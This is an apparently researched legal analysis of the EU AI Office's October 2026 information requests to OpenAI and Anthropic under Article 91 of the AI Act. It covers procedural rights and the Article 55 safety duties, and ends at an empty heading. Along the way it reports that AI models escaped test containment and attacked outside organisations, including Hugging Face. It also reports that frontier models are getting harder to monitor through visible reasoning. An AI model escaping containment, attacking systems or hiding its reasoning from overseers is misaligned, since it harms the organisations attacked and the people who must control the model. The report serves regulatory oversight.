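# The legal basis for the EU AI Office's October 2026 information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

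## What the AI Office asked, and the law behind it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the companies that develop these models. In October 2026 it asked two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, for information about incidents in which their models had left test environments and broken into outside organisations. The Commission had gained formal enforcement powers over such companies only on 2 August.

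Article 91 of the Act fits these requests. It lets the Commission demand documents and answers from the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. The main duties at stake are in Article 55 and apply only to the most capable models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists risk assessment and mitigation, serious-incident reporting and cybersecurity measures as examples of these duties.

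Both points are inferences. Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published the letters, and the Commission's official account, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November), cites no article number. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the small Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, explicitly attributes letters to Article 91, but those are an earlier batch from August. Article 91 is still a fairly safe inference for the October letters, because it is the Act's dedicated power for questioning model providers and the Commission calls the letters "requests for information", the article's own term. A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, so publishing the letters would settle the matter.

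### The incidents

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects these two incidents with the October requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) links to earlier Swiss reports on the disclosures, dated 22 July for OpenAI's and 31 July for Anthropic's.

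The number of known cases then grew. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), and it identified Claude Mythos 5 as the model in one of them. Press accounts of the requests don't name the OpenAI products involved, referring only to "models" or "agents" (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools). Meta also had an incident, mentioned in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), but the Commission has named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of questions about loss of control.

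It is unclear which of these models were already on sale in the EU. This matters because most of a provider's duties depend on whether a model has been placed on the market, meaning made available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. When reporters asked in September, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the German news site heise. Both companies sell models in Europe, but the versions under test may not have been among them.

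It is also unclear whether the incidents harmed anyone in the EU. Three European advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asserted in an open letter to EU leaders that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has been more cautious, putting the point to the two companies as a question.

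### Chronology

- July 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents. On 30 July the Commission announced the coming start of enforcement.
- 2 August: The Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained its powers to investigate providers of general-purpose models and enforce their obligations, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.
- 24 August: The AI Office sent its first formal requests, under the title "Simple request for information". The date and the title come from Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
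- 26 August: Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She named no recipients.
- 1 September: The Commission spoke publicly of requests to dozens of companies. Virkkunen wrote that it was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).
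- 11 September: A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents by saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".
- 9 October: The scientific panel, the group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, held a special meeting with Virkkunen. The agenda, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, covered loss of control of models, the "monitorability" of models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. On the same day dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic.
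- 14 October: Virkkunen described the AI Office's requests in a speech in Dublin without naming any company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic that day.
- 25 November: The Commission published its account of what it had asked the two companies, two days after the panel's second regular meeting.
- 4 December: Bloomberg reported, from unnamed people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A spokesperson answered that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

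That last answer is the best guide to the legal position in early December. By the Commission's own account, it had only asked questions, although headlines since mid-October had described the two companies as under investigation.

### The August requests and the October requests

The letters of 24 August differ in recipients and purpose from the later letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, though much of the coverage conflates them.

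The August letters covered two subjects, and reports conflict on who received which. Euractiv, relying on the interview with Virkkunen, reports that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security, while more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The copyright letters went to developers that had not published the training-data summary the Act requires or had not answered informal queries. A Reuters dispatch of 9 October, carried in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), reports instead that more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security in late August, and that questions about transparency and copyright followed. The spokesman whom Borak cites mentioned both subjects and more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, but did not specify which companies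 received which questions.

The Euractiv version is more likely. It comes from the responsible commissioner in the week the letters went out, and it agrees with her remarks to the scientific panel on 9 October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports her remarks that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The spokesman's figure is also consistent with this version if it counts both groups together. The Reuters dispatch puts the maximum fine at 7% of turnover, but the Commission gives 3% for these providers, so the dispatch may have condensed other details too. The number of companies that received the security questions remains unknown.

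It is also uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the request did not concern every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some, which could well include these two. In October she named both as recipients and said that several Chinese firms had received binding requests, in an interview that Inside IT reports from the German news agency dpa. The reported incidents involve no Chinese firm, so this part of her answer seems to refer to the August requests. However, the article presents the demand to OpenAI and Anthropic as a response to the cyberattacks.

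The same ambiguity affects the date of the incident requests. The dpa report shows that some request had reached the two companies by 9 October. The European Commission says that the scientific panel has contributed questions to the incident requests "since" its meeting on that date, so at least some of the questions went out afterwards. The dpa report may have been describing the August letters, or a first letter about the incidents may have gone out by 9 October, with the panel's questions in a follow-up. According to Uuk, the news site Rapporteur wrote in November that the Commission had asked for "additional information", which fits either explanation.

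Bloomberg's sources place the incident requests in October, which is consistent with everything else, but the exact day cannot be determined from the Commission's statements or the wire reports. Virkkunen's Dublin speech does not help, because she said the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", the same subjects she had given Euractiv in August.

According to Constantin's summary, Euronews reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Commission has not confirmed this, but it matches the practice the Commission had already announced. On its help site for the Act, the Commission says it tries voluntary "technical compliance dialogues" first and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

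### The questions

According to the Commission's account of 25 November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for:

- all instances in which their models breached containment, that is, got out of the closed environment meant to hold them;
- whether the incidents affected the EU;
- what the companies have changed in their risk assessment, and in their safety and security practices, as a result.

A Commission spokesperson gave Rapporteur much the same list. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, adds that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected any organisation based in the EU.

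The word "all" in the first question extends the inquiry beyond the cases that made headlines in July to any breach the companies know of, including any that did no damage outside. An answer covering only Hugging Face, or only the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure, would be incomplete. The second question probably has a legal purpose as well as a factual one, since the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU. The AI Office can use the answers to the third to compare the companies' conduct before and after the incidents with the duties in Article 55. These links between the questions and the articles are interpretations of the Act, and the Commission has not set them out.

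The spokesperson said the AI Office also wants information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a subject missing from the Commission's published list. One common way to supervise an advanced model is to read the reasoning it writes out while working on a task, which works less well if the model can do more of the work without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The question may have come from the scientific panel, which had discussed monitorability on 9 October, but the Commission has not said which questions the panel supplied.

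The August questions were about developers' general practices. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. On 9 October she said that security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. So the AI Office had already asked some developers about containment in general before it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to account for particular failures.

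### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Most of the AI Act regulates AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and it sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses. Articles 51 to 56 set separate rules for general-purpose models, because one model can be built into thousands of products whose uses its developer cannot list in advance. The European Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but some rules for AI systems apply later. Uuk notes that certain organisations that use high-risk systems will not have to assess the impact on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027.

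Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and lawyers dispute what that exclusion means for the summer's incidents. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A business that only buys access to Claude for its customer service is not a provider of Claude.

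According to the European Commission, every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train it. These duties have little to do with a model that breaks out of a test. The duties relevant to such an incident apply only to models with systemic risk.

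Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The summer's incidents involved loss of control and cyber offence, which are both on the European Commission's list of large-scale risks for these models. The list also includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

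One of the two ways a model can carry systemic risk under Article 51 is by having high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so under the Act a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

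Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. This duty can therefore arise during development, before the model is on sale, and the Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. In its notification, a provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite the computing power used to develop it.

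The other way is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Computation is then only one of several factors in Annex XIII to the Act, along with the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. The Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power agents, though it calls its views on agents preliminary. It could therefore in principle bring a smaller but highly autonomous model under Article 55.

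The Commission has not said in its statements about the incidents how the models involved are classified. The leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic very likely meet the threshold in 2026, and the Commission's questions about risk assessment presuppose that the companies have duties of this kind. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). This transitional rule is unlikely to matter much, because it doesn't cover models released later.

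### The Commission and its AI Office

The AI Office has no legal personality. Its staff read the documents, question providers and prepare decisions, but the powers belong to the Commission, which would open proceedings or impose a fine. National regulators enforce much of the rest of the Act but have no such role over model providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* contrasts this centralised enforcement with EU data protection law, where 27 national systems of enforcement have produced delay and inconsistency.

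The office is fairly small for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, asked about the office's capacity, said 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. In the same reply, she said that from August 2026 requests for information, and access to models where necessary, would "become mandatory". Providers had to meet their duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not formally enforce them until August 2026.

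The scientific panel provides much of the outside expertise. Its 60 members serve in a personal capacity, and their tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. The Commission says the panel contributed questions to the October requests. It has not said that the panel issued a formal alert about either company.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 states its duties in broad terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into detailed commitments. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission points out that several passages in that chapter deal with a model's autonomous capabilities and its use as an agent. This makes the chapter the natural standard for assessing the summer's incidents.

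The Code is voluntary. Under the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they meet their obligations until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. Providers that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A breach of the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act, but it deprives a signatory of its simplest proof of compliance and gives the AI Office an obvious starting point for questions.

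OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, as did Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has a similar name and more than 180 signatories, but it has no bearing on the October requests.

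## The power to request documents and information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information to find out what happened in a particular test, which a signature on the Code of Practice does not show the AI Office. The 2026 "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the article's five short paragraphs. The European Commission's *Article 91* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 with a label on each amended passage, and there are no labels on Article 91.

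### Documents and "additional information"

Under Article 91(1), the Commission may request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55. For the most capable models, this includes technical documentation, test results and records of serious incidents. The Commission may also request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The law firm Orrick (2024) lists technical documentation, capabilities and risk assessments among the information the Commission can request.

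The wording applies the condition of necessity only to the additional information. A provider must have the documentation anyway, so the Commission need not explain why it wants a copy, although the general EU principle of proportionality still applies. Additional information, such as a list of every containment breach or an account of what a company changed afterwards, may not exist in writing until somebody asks for it. The Commission can make a company compile such material, but only if the Commission needs it to assess compliance.

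Most of the reported questions to OpenAI and Anthropic seem to fall under "additional information". Both companies signed the Code, which commits them to sending the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports. The office therefore probably had much of the standard documentation before October.

Article 91 lets the Commission request information to assess compliance without first suspecting an infringement, whereas in competition law the EU courts expect it to have reasonable grounds for suspicion before it compels a company to answer. The August letters were broad compliance checks of the kind Article 91 allows. Mätzler, whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. This makes it more likely that the October questions also concern that article.

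However, the Commission can use Article 91 only against the provider of the model concerned. It cannot use the article to make Hugging Face, or the three organisations that Claude attacked, describe what happened to them. It can ask them for help, but they may decline. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is broader because it also lets the Commission question other businesses that are likely to know about a suspected infringement.

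Sending a request does not open formal proceedings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules for cases against model providers, allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens a case that could end in a fine. A request immediately restarts the five-year period within which the Commission may impose a fine for the conduct under investigation. If an infringement ended in July 2026, the period would normally run out in July 2031, but a request in October 2026 would extend it to October 2031. Further requests could extend it again, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

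### Structured dialogue

Under Article 91(2), the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission sends a request. The dialogue is optional, so a company cannot object to a request on the ground that no dialogue came first. The Act sets no specific penalty for declining a dialogue, though a company that declines can expect a formal request.

It is unclear whether the AI Office held a structured dialogue with OpenAI or Anthropic. Euronews reported that voluntary documents came first and formal requests followed. That order would be expected under Article 91(2), but informal contact could also have produced it. The difference matters slightly in law because an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, as a request does.

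### What a request must state

Article 91(4) lists what the Commission must put in every request:

- the legal basis;
- the purpose;
- the information it wants;
- the period for answering;
- the fines under Article 101 for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore known the stated legal basis since their letters arrived, but the public still doesn't know it. Article 91 does not forbid recipients from publishing their letters. Outsiders could also ask the Commission for copies under Regulation 1049/2001, which governs access to EU documents. The Commission may refuse if disclosure would undermine an investigation, and it probably would while it is still assessing the replies.

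The statement of purpose matters because it is the standard for judging what information the Commission needs. EU competition law also requires such a statement. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision that sent a cement producer a very long questionnaire with only a vague, generic description of the suspected infringement. It did so partly because the Commission had been investigating for more than two years and could have been more precise. A company can expect less detail at the start of an inquiry.

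The Act sets no minimum or maximum period for answering. Under the 2026 procedural rules, the Commission must take account of the facts, the law and the interests of those concerned when it sets a deadline. It may grant more time if the provider gives reasons before the deadline passes. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, so they were in force for both the August and the October letters.

### The Commission's own request or the scientific panel's

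The Commission can send a request on its own initiative under Article 91(1) or at the request of the scientific panel under Article 91(3). In the second case, the test is whether the panel needs the information for its own tasks and whether the request is proportionate to them. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. A rapporteur, the panel member responsible for a particular task, makes the request. At least a third of the panel must authorise it, which means 20 of the current 60 members.
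2. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than the task requires.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receipt of the complete request to assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
4. If the office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to issue the request. If it does not, it must give the panel its reasons.
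5. The rapporteur and the contributors, the members who assist with the task, may see the answers for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare what the information is for and how they will protect it.

Article 91(3) of the Act appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph deals with the selection of experts. The tasks are in Article 68(3), which the implementing regulation cites. The consolidated text still has the original reference, though it is unlikely to cause a court much difficulty.

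The evidence mostly points to Article 91(1), although a panel request under Article 91(3) made at the panel's meeting on 9 October could have passed the AI Office's review by 23 October. The European Commission calls the letters "the AI Office's requests for information" and says only that the panel "contributed questions" to them. It mentions no rapporteur, no authorisation by a third of the members and no panel task that depended on the answers. The published questions are mostly about the companies' own conduct, which is what the Commission would ask about when assessing compliance. The panel's job includes supporting enforcement, so its members can suggest questions without using Article 91(3).

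The question about whether new models are becoming harder to monitor falls less clearly under Article 91(1), since it is partly a general scientific question and the panel might want the answer for its own work. It can still come under the article because a provider that cannot monitor its model may have trouble assessing and reducing the model's risks.

The panel could also have prompted the requests with a qualified alert, a formal warning about a systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel, which is 31 members, must support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, and it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts. A letter prompted by an alert would still be an ordinary request under Article 91(1).

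The choice of route affects who sees the replies. Under Article 91(3), the rapporteur and contributors can normally see them, unless the AI Office identifies a security or confidentiality risk. The panel has no comparable access under Article 91(1), so a member who suggested a question for OpenAI may never see the answer.

### Why the August letters were called "simple"

The title of the August letters, "Simple request for information", contains a technical term from other fields of EU law. Under Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the main procedural law for competition cases, the Commission may ask for information either by simple request or by decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading. It must answer a request made by decision, and it can challenge the decision in court. Article 67 of the DSA has the same two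 forms, with slightly stricter rules on incomplete answers.

The AI Act has only one form, as the comparison shows:

| | Competition law (Regulation 1/2003) | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of request | Simple request or decision | Simple request or decision | Request for information |
| Fine for an incorrect or misleading answer | Yes, for both forms | Yes, for both forms | Yes |
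| Fine for an incomplete answer | Only after a decision | Yes, for both forms | Yes |
| Fine for no answer | Only after a decision | Only after a decision | Yes |
| Must the Commission mention the right to go to court? | Only in a decision | Only in a decision | Article 91 does not require it |

The list in Article 91(4) closely follows the DSA's paragraph on simple requests, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the next DSA paragraph, on requests by decision. Yet Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, as it can under the DSA when a provider fails to comply with a request by decision.

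The implementing rules do not add the missing distinction. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission* that the Commission was drafting rules on investigations, evaluations, confidentiality and sanctions that would draw on precedents. The final version covers model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to a fine. It requires a decision when the Commission demands access to a model, but has no comparable requirement for requests for information. The 2025 rules on the panel mention a "decision" to issue a request, but this may mean only the Commission's internal decision to send the letter.

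Even so, the AI Office may be following the two-step practice. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, and a company that ignores the new request risks a fine. The Commission describes the procedure in almost the same way when it announces requests under the DSA. This similarity and the title of the August letters suggest that it is applying its DSA procedure to the AI Act.

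The text of the Act allows the Commission to fine a company for ignoring the first letter, but the Commission would still have good reason to send a second. Article 91(4) requires a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not about fines for failing to reply. A company that had received a letter marked "simple" could therefore argue that it had no fair warning of a duty to answer. A second letter with an explicit warning would remove that argument.

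Despite the label, Virkkunen's remark in Agence Europe that requests would become mandatory suggests that the Commission does not regard answers as voluntary. It is unknown whether the October letters had the same title. Whether answers are voluntary matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic now that both have replied. Their remaining risk is that the Commission finds an answer incomplete or misleading, for which it can fine them whatever the letter's title.

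The missing distinction also makes it harder to say whether a company can challenge a request directly. The EU courts review acts that have binding legal effects. In competition law, these include requests made by decision but not simple requests. A provider could argue that an Article 91 request is binding because refusal can lead to a fine. The Commission could answer that a letter it calls a simple request is only a preparatory step. No EU court has decided this yet.

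A company could instead refuse to answer and contest any fine. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so refusing is a risky way to test whether a question was lawful.

### Who answers for a US company

Article 91(5) requires the provider or its representative to supply the information. For a company, this means the people authorised to represent it by law or under its statutes. Lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible if their answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. For example, OpenAI could still be fined if its law firm left an incident out of the reply.

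Article 54 also requires providers established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside the EU, by written mandate, before they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and gives the AI Office the information it needs to verify compliance. The AI Office may contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. Some free and open-source models are exempt, but models with systemic risk are not.

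A letter to an EU representative can therefore be valid even if nobody at the company's headquarters received one. The provider must give its representative the means to do the job. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This duty gives the representative a reason to press the provider for complete answers.

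OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries that could represent them under Article 54. The Commission has not said who represents either company or to whom it addressed the letters. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expected providers to have appointed a representative by the time of the August requests.

### Confidentiality and the right to be heard

The answers may contain trade secrets and details of security weaknesses. Article 78 obliges the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they receive, including trade secrets and source code. It also limits authorities to data they strictly need, and requires them to protect the data and delete it when they no longer need it. The European Commission says that members of the scientific panel have signed confidentiality declarations.

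Confidentiality becomes more complicated if the Commission opens proceedings, because a company facing a possible fine is allowed to see the evidence against it, some of which may come from a competitor. The Commission might, for example, use Anthropic's description of its containment methods in a case against OpenAI. Under the 2026 procedural rules, OpenAI would see a version without business secrets. The full text would normally go only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom OpenAI had named in advance, and they could not share it with OpenAI. In exceptional cases, the Commission could withhold a document even from them.

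Companies have to claim confidentiality for their business secrets. The Commission can set a deadline for them to mark the secrets, give reasons and supply a redacted version. If a company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, the authority must also give the company at least ten working days to comment before taking the measure.

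Not all of this probably applies to a request for information, because the Commission would then have to hear OpenAI before sending it a request. More specific procedural rights elsewhere in the Act also take precedence over Article 94, and Article 91(4) lists what a request must contain. The right to be heard is more likely to matter when the Commission orders a company to change something. But a provider could still rely on Article 94 to argue that a binding request should explain how to challenge it. No EU court has yet interpreted Article 94.

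### Lawyer-client privilege

The AI Act has no rule on communications between a company and its lawyers. Protection for these communications would have to come from general principles of EU law, which the Court of Justice developed in competition cases. In *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), the Court protected written communications with a lawyer if they served the client's rights of defence and the lawyer was independent and entitled to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals* (2010), it confirmed that communications with in-house lawyers are not protected.

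These limits could matter a great deal to OpenAI and Anthropic, because an American company that discovers its model has broken into someone else's network is likely to call its in-house lawyers and a US law firm. Under the competition case law, the Commission could demand both sets of communications, even if US law protects them. Advice from an independent lawyer in Brussels or Dublin could be protected, but forwarding the engineers' logs and technical reports to that lawyer would not make them privileged.

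The Court may be moving towards broader protection. In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* (2022), a tax case, it linked the confidentiality of legal advice to the fundamental right to private life and did not limit that confidentiality to litigation. This reasoning makes it hard to argue that privilege exists only in competition law. But the Court did not extend this protection to in-house or American lawyers, and no court has yet applied either line of cases to an AI Act request.

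### The right not to admit an infringement

Companies under investigation in the EU have no general right to silence. The leading case is *Orkem v Commission* (1989), which concerned a suspected cartel among plastics producers. The Court held that the Commission may compel a company to supply facts and documents, even if they help prove that the company committed an infringement. But the Commission may not compel answers that would amount to an admission, because the Commission must prove the infringement itself.

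Under this distinction, the Court allowed questions about when the producers had met and who had attended. It struck out questions about the purpose of their action on prices, because answering would have meant admitting an agreement to fix them. In *Commission v SGL Carbon* (2006), the Court confirmed that a company must hand over existing documents even if they are incriminating.

No EU court has yet applied the *Orkem* rule to the AI Act, but it would probably carry over. The Court derived the rule from the rights of defence, which are a general principle of EU law, and an AI Act investigation, like a competition investigation, can end in a large fine. The main uncertainty is whether the Commission's first AI Act letter compels a company to answer. The rule protects companies from compulsion, and a company in a competition case can decline to answer a simple request. If the Commission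 treats its first letter as equally optional, it can argue that it has compelled nobody. But if a company can be fined for not answering that letter, the rule should apply from the start.

### Testing one of the October questions

The exact wording of the Commission's question about "all instances" of breached containment is not public, but the question is specific enough to assess under these rules.

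The Commission would satisfy the purpose requirement if it wrote in the letter, for example, that it was assessing compliance with Article 55 after the incidents disclosed in July. Referring only to "compliance with the AI Act" would be weaker, because the company could not tell which duty was at issue or judge what information the Commission needed. However, the early stage of the inquiry would count in the Commission's favour under *HeidelbergCement*. Both companies also know the background, since they disclosed the incidents themselves.

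The Commission could also show fairly easily that most of the question is necessary. The competition courts ask whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it sent the request, that the information would help it decide whether there had been an infringement. A list of breaches would pass that test because a single escape could be bad luck, but twenty similar ones would suggest a weakness in the company's safeguards. Breaches that harmed nobody could also help to reveal such a weakness.

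The word "all" is easier to challenge. A question with no start date would cover breaches from before August 2025, when model providers' duties under the Act began. The letter would also need to define containment, because reading one forbidden file in a test is very different from attacking an outside network. A company could object that information about models still in testing cannot be necessary, because the Act does not cover them. The Commission could reasonably reply, at least at this stage, that it needs to know which models were involved and whether they were already on the market before it can decide whether the Act applies.

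Self-incrimination depends on the wording. Three possible versions of the question show where the limit would probably lie:

- "Give the date, the model and the systems reached for each breach" asks for facts. The company would have to answer, even if the list was damaging.
- "Provide your internal reports on each breach" asks for existing documents. The company would have to hand them over, apart from any that were privileged.
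- "Explain why your safeguards did not meet the requirements of Article 55" assumes an infringement and asks the company to confirm it. The company could probably refuse.

The published summary is closest to the first version. The Act does not prohibit containment breaches as such, so a company that lists them has not admitted breaking the law. It can still argue that it assessed the risks properly and that the breach happened despite reasonable precautions.

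The Commission's question about what the companies have since changed is closer to the limit, because a long list of improvements might suggest that the earlier safeguards were inadequate. But a company can describe what it changed without saying that its previous practice was unlawful. It would have a stronger objection if the Commission asked which changes had been necessary to comply with Article 55.

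## Duties to assess risk, test models and keep them secure

The AI Office will compare the companies' answers mainly with Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. One is to report serious incidents. The other three concern how a company tests its models, manages their risks and protects them. In the wording that the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, they are:

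- Point (a): to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document it.
- Point (b): to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources", that may stem from the development, marketing or use of the model.
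- Point (d): to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), left Article 55 unchanged. It amended Article 56(6), which requires the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in Article 55 and to publish the result.

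None of the three duties requires a company to prevent every failure. Point (d) requires "adequate" protection, and mitigating a risk under point (b) means reducing it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, a law firm's copy of the relevant passage in the Act's preamble, also describes serious incidents that happen "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks". A model's escape from a test is therefore not enough to prove a breach. The Commission would have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate given what it knew at the time.

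The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out those precautions in detail, although following it does not conclusively prove compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The experts who led the drafting expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of the models covered.

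### Which question tests which duty

The table below is an inference from the Act and the Code. The first four rows cover topics from Virkkunen's October remarks, as Constantin reports them, and the last three come from the Commission's later accounts of its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Reported topic | Duty in Article 55(1) | Main provisions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of models against theft | (d) | Measures 6.1 and 6.2, Appendix 4 |
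| Containment of models | (b), possibly also (d) | Measures 4.2 and 5.1, Appendix 4.4 |
| External evaluation | (a) and (b) | Measure 3.5, Appendix 3.5 |
| Monitoring of use | (b) | Measure 3.5 |
| Changes to risk assessment | (b) | Measures 1.3 and 7.6 |
| Changes to safety and security practices | (b) and (d) | Measures 5.1 and 6.2 |
| Models that are harder to monitor | (a) and (b) | Measures 3.2, 5.1 and 7.5 |

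Containment is the hardest topic to match to a specific point of Article 55. Virkkunen treated it as part of security when she described the subjects of the letters, but she did not say which point applied.

### Model evaluation and outside evaluators

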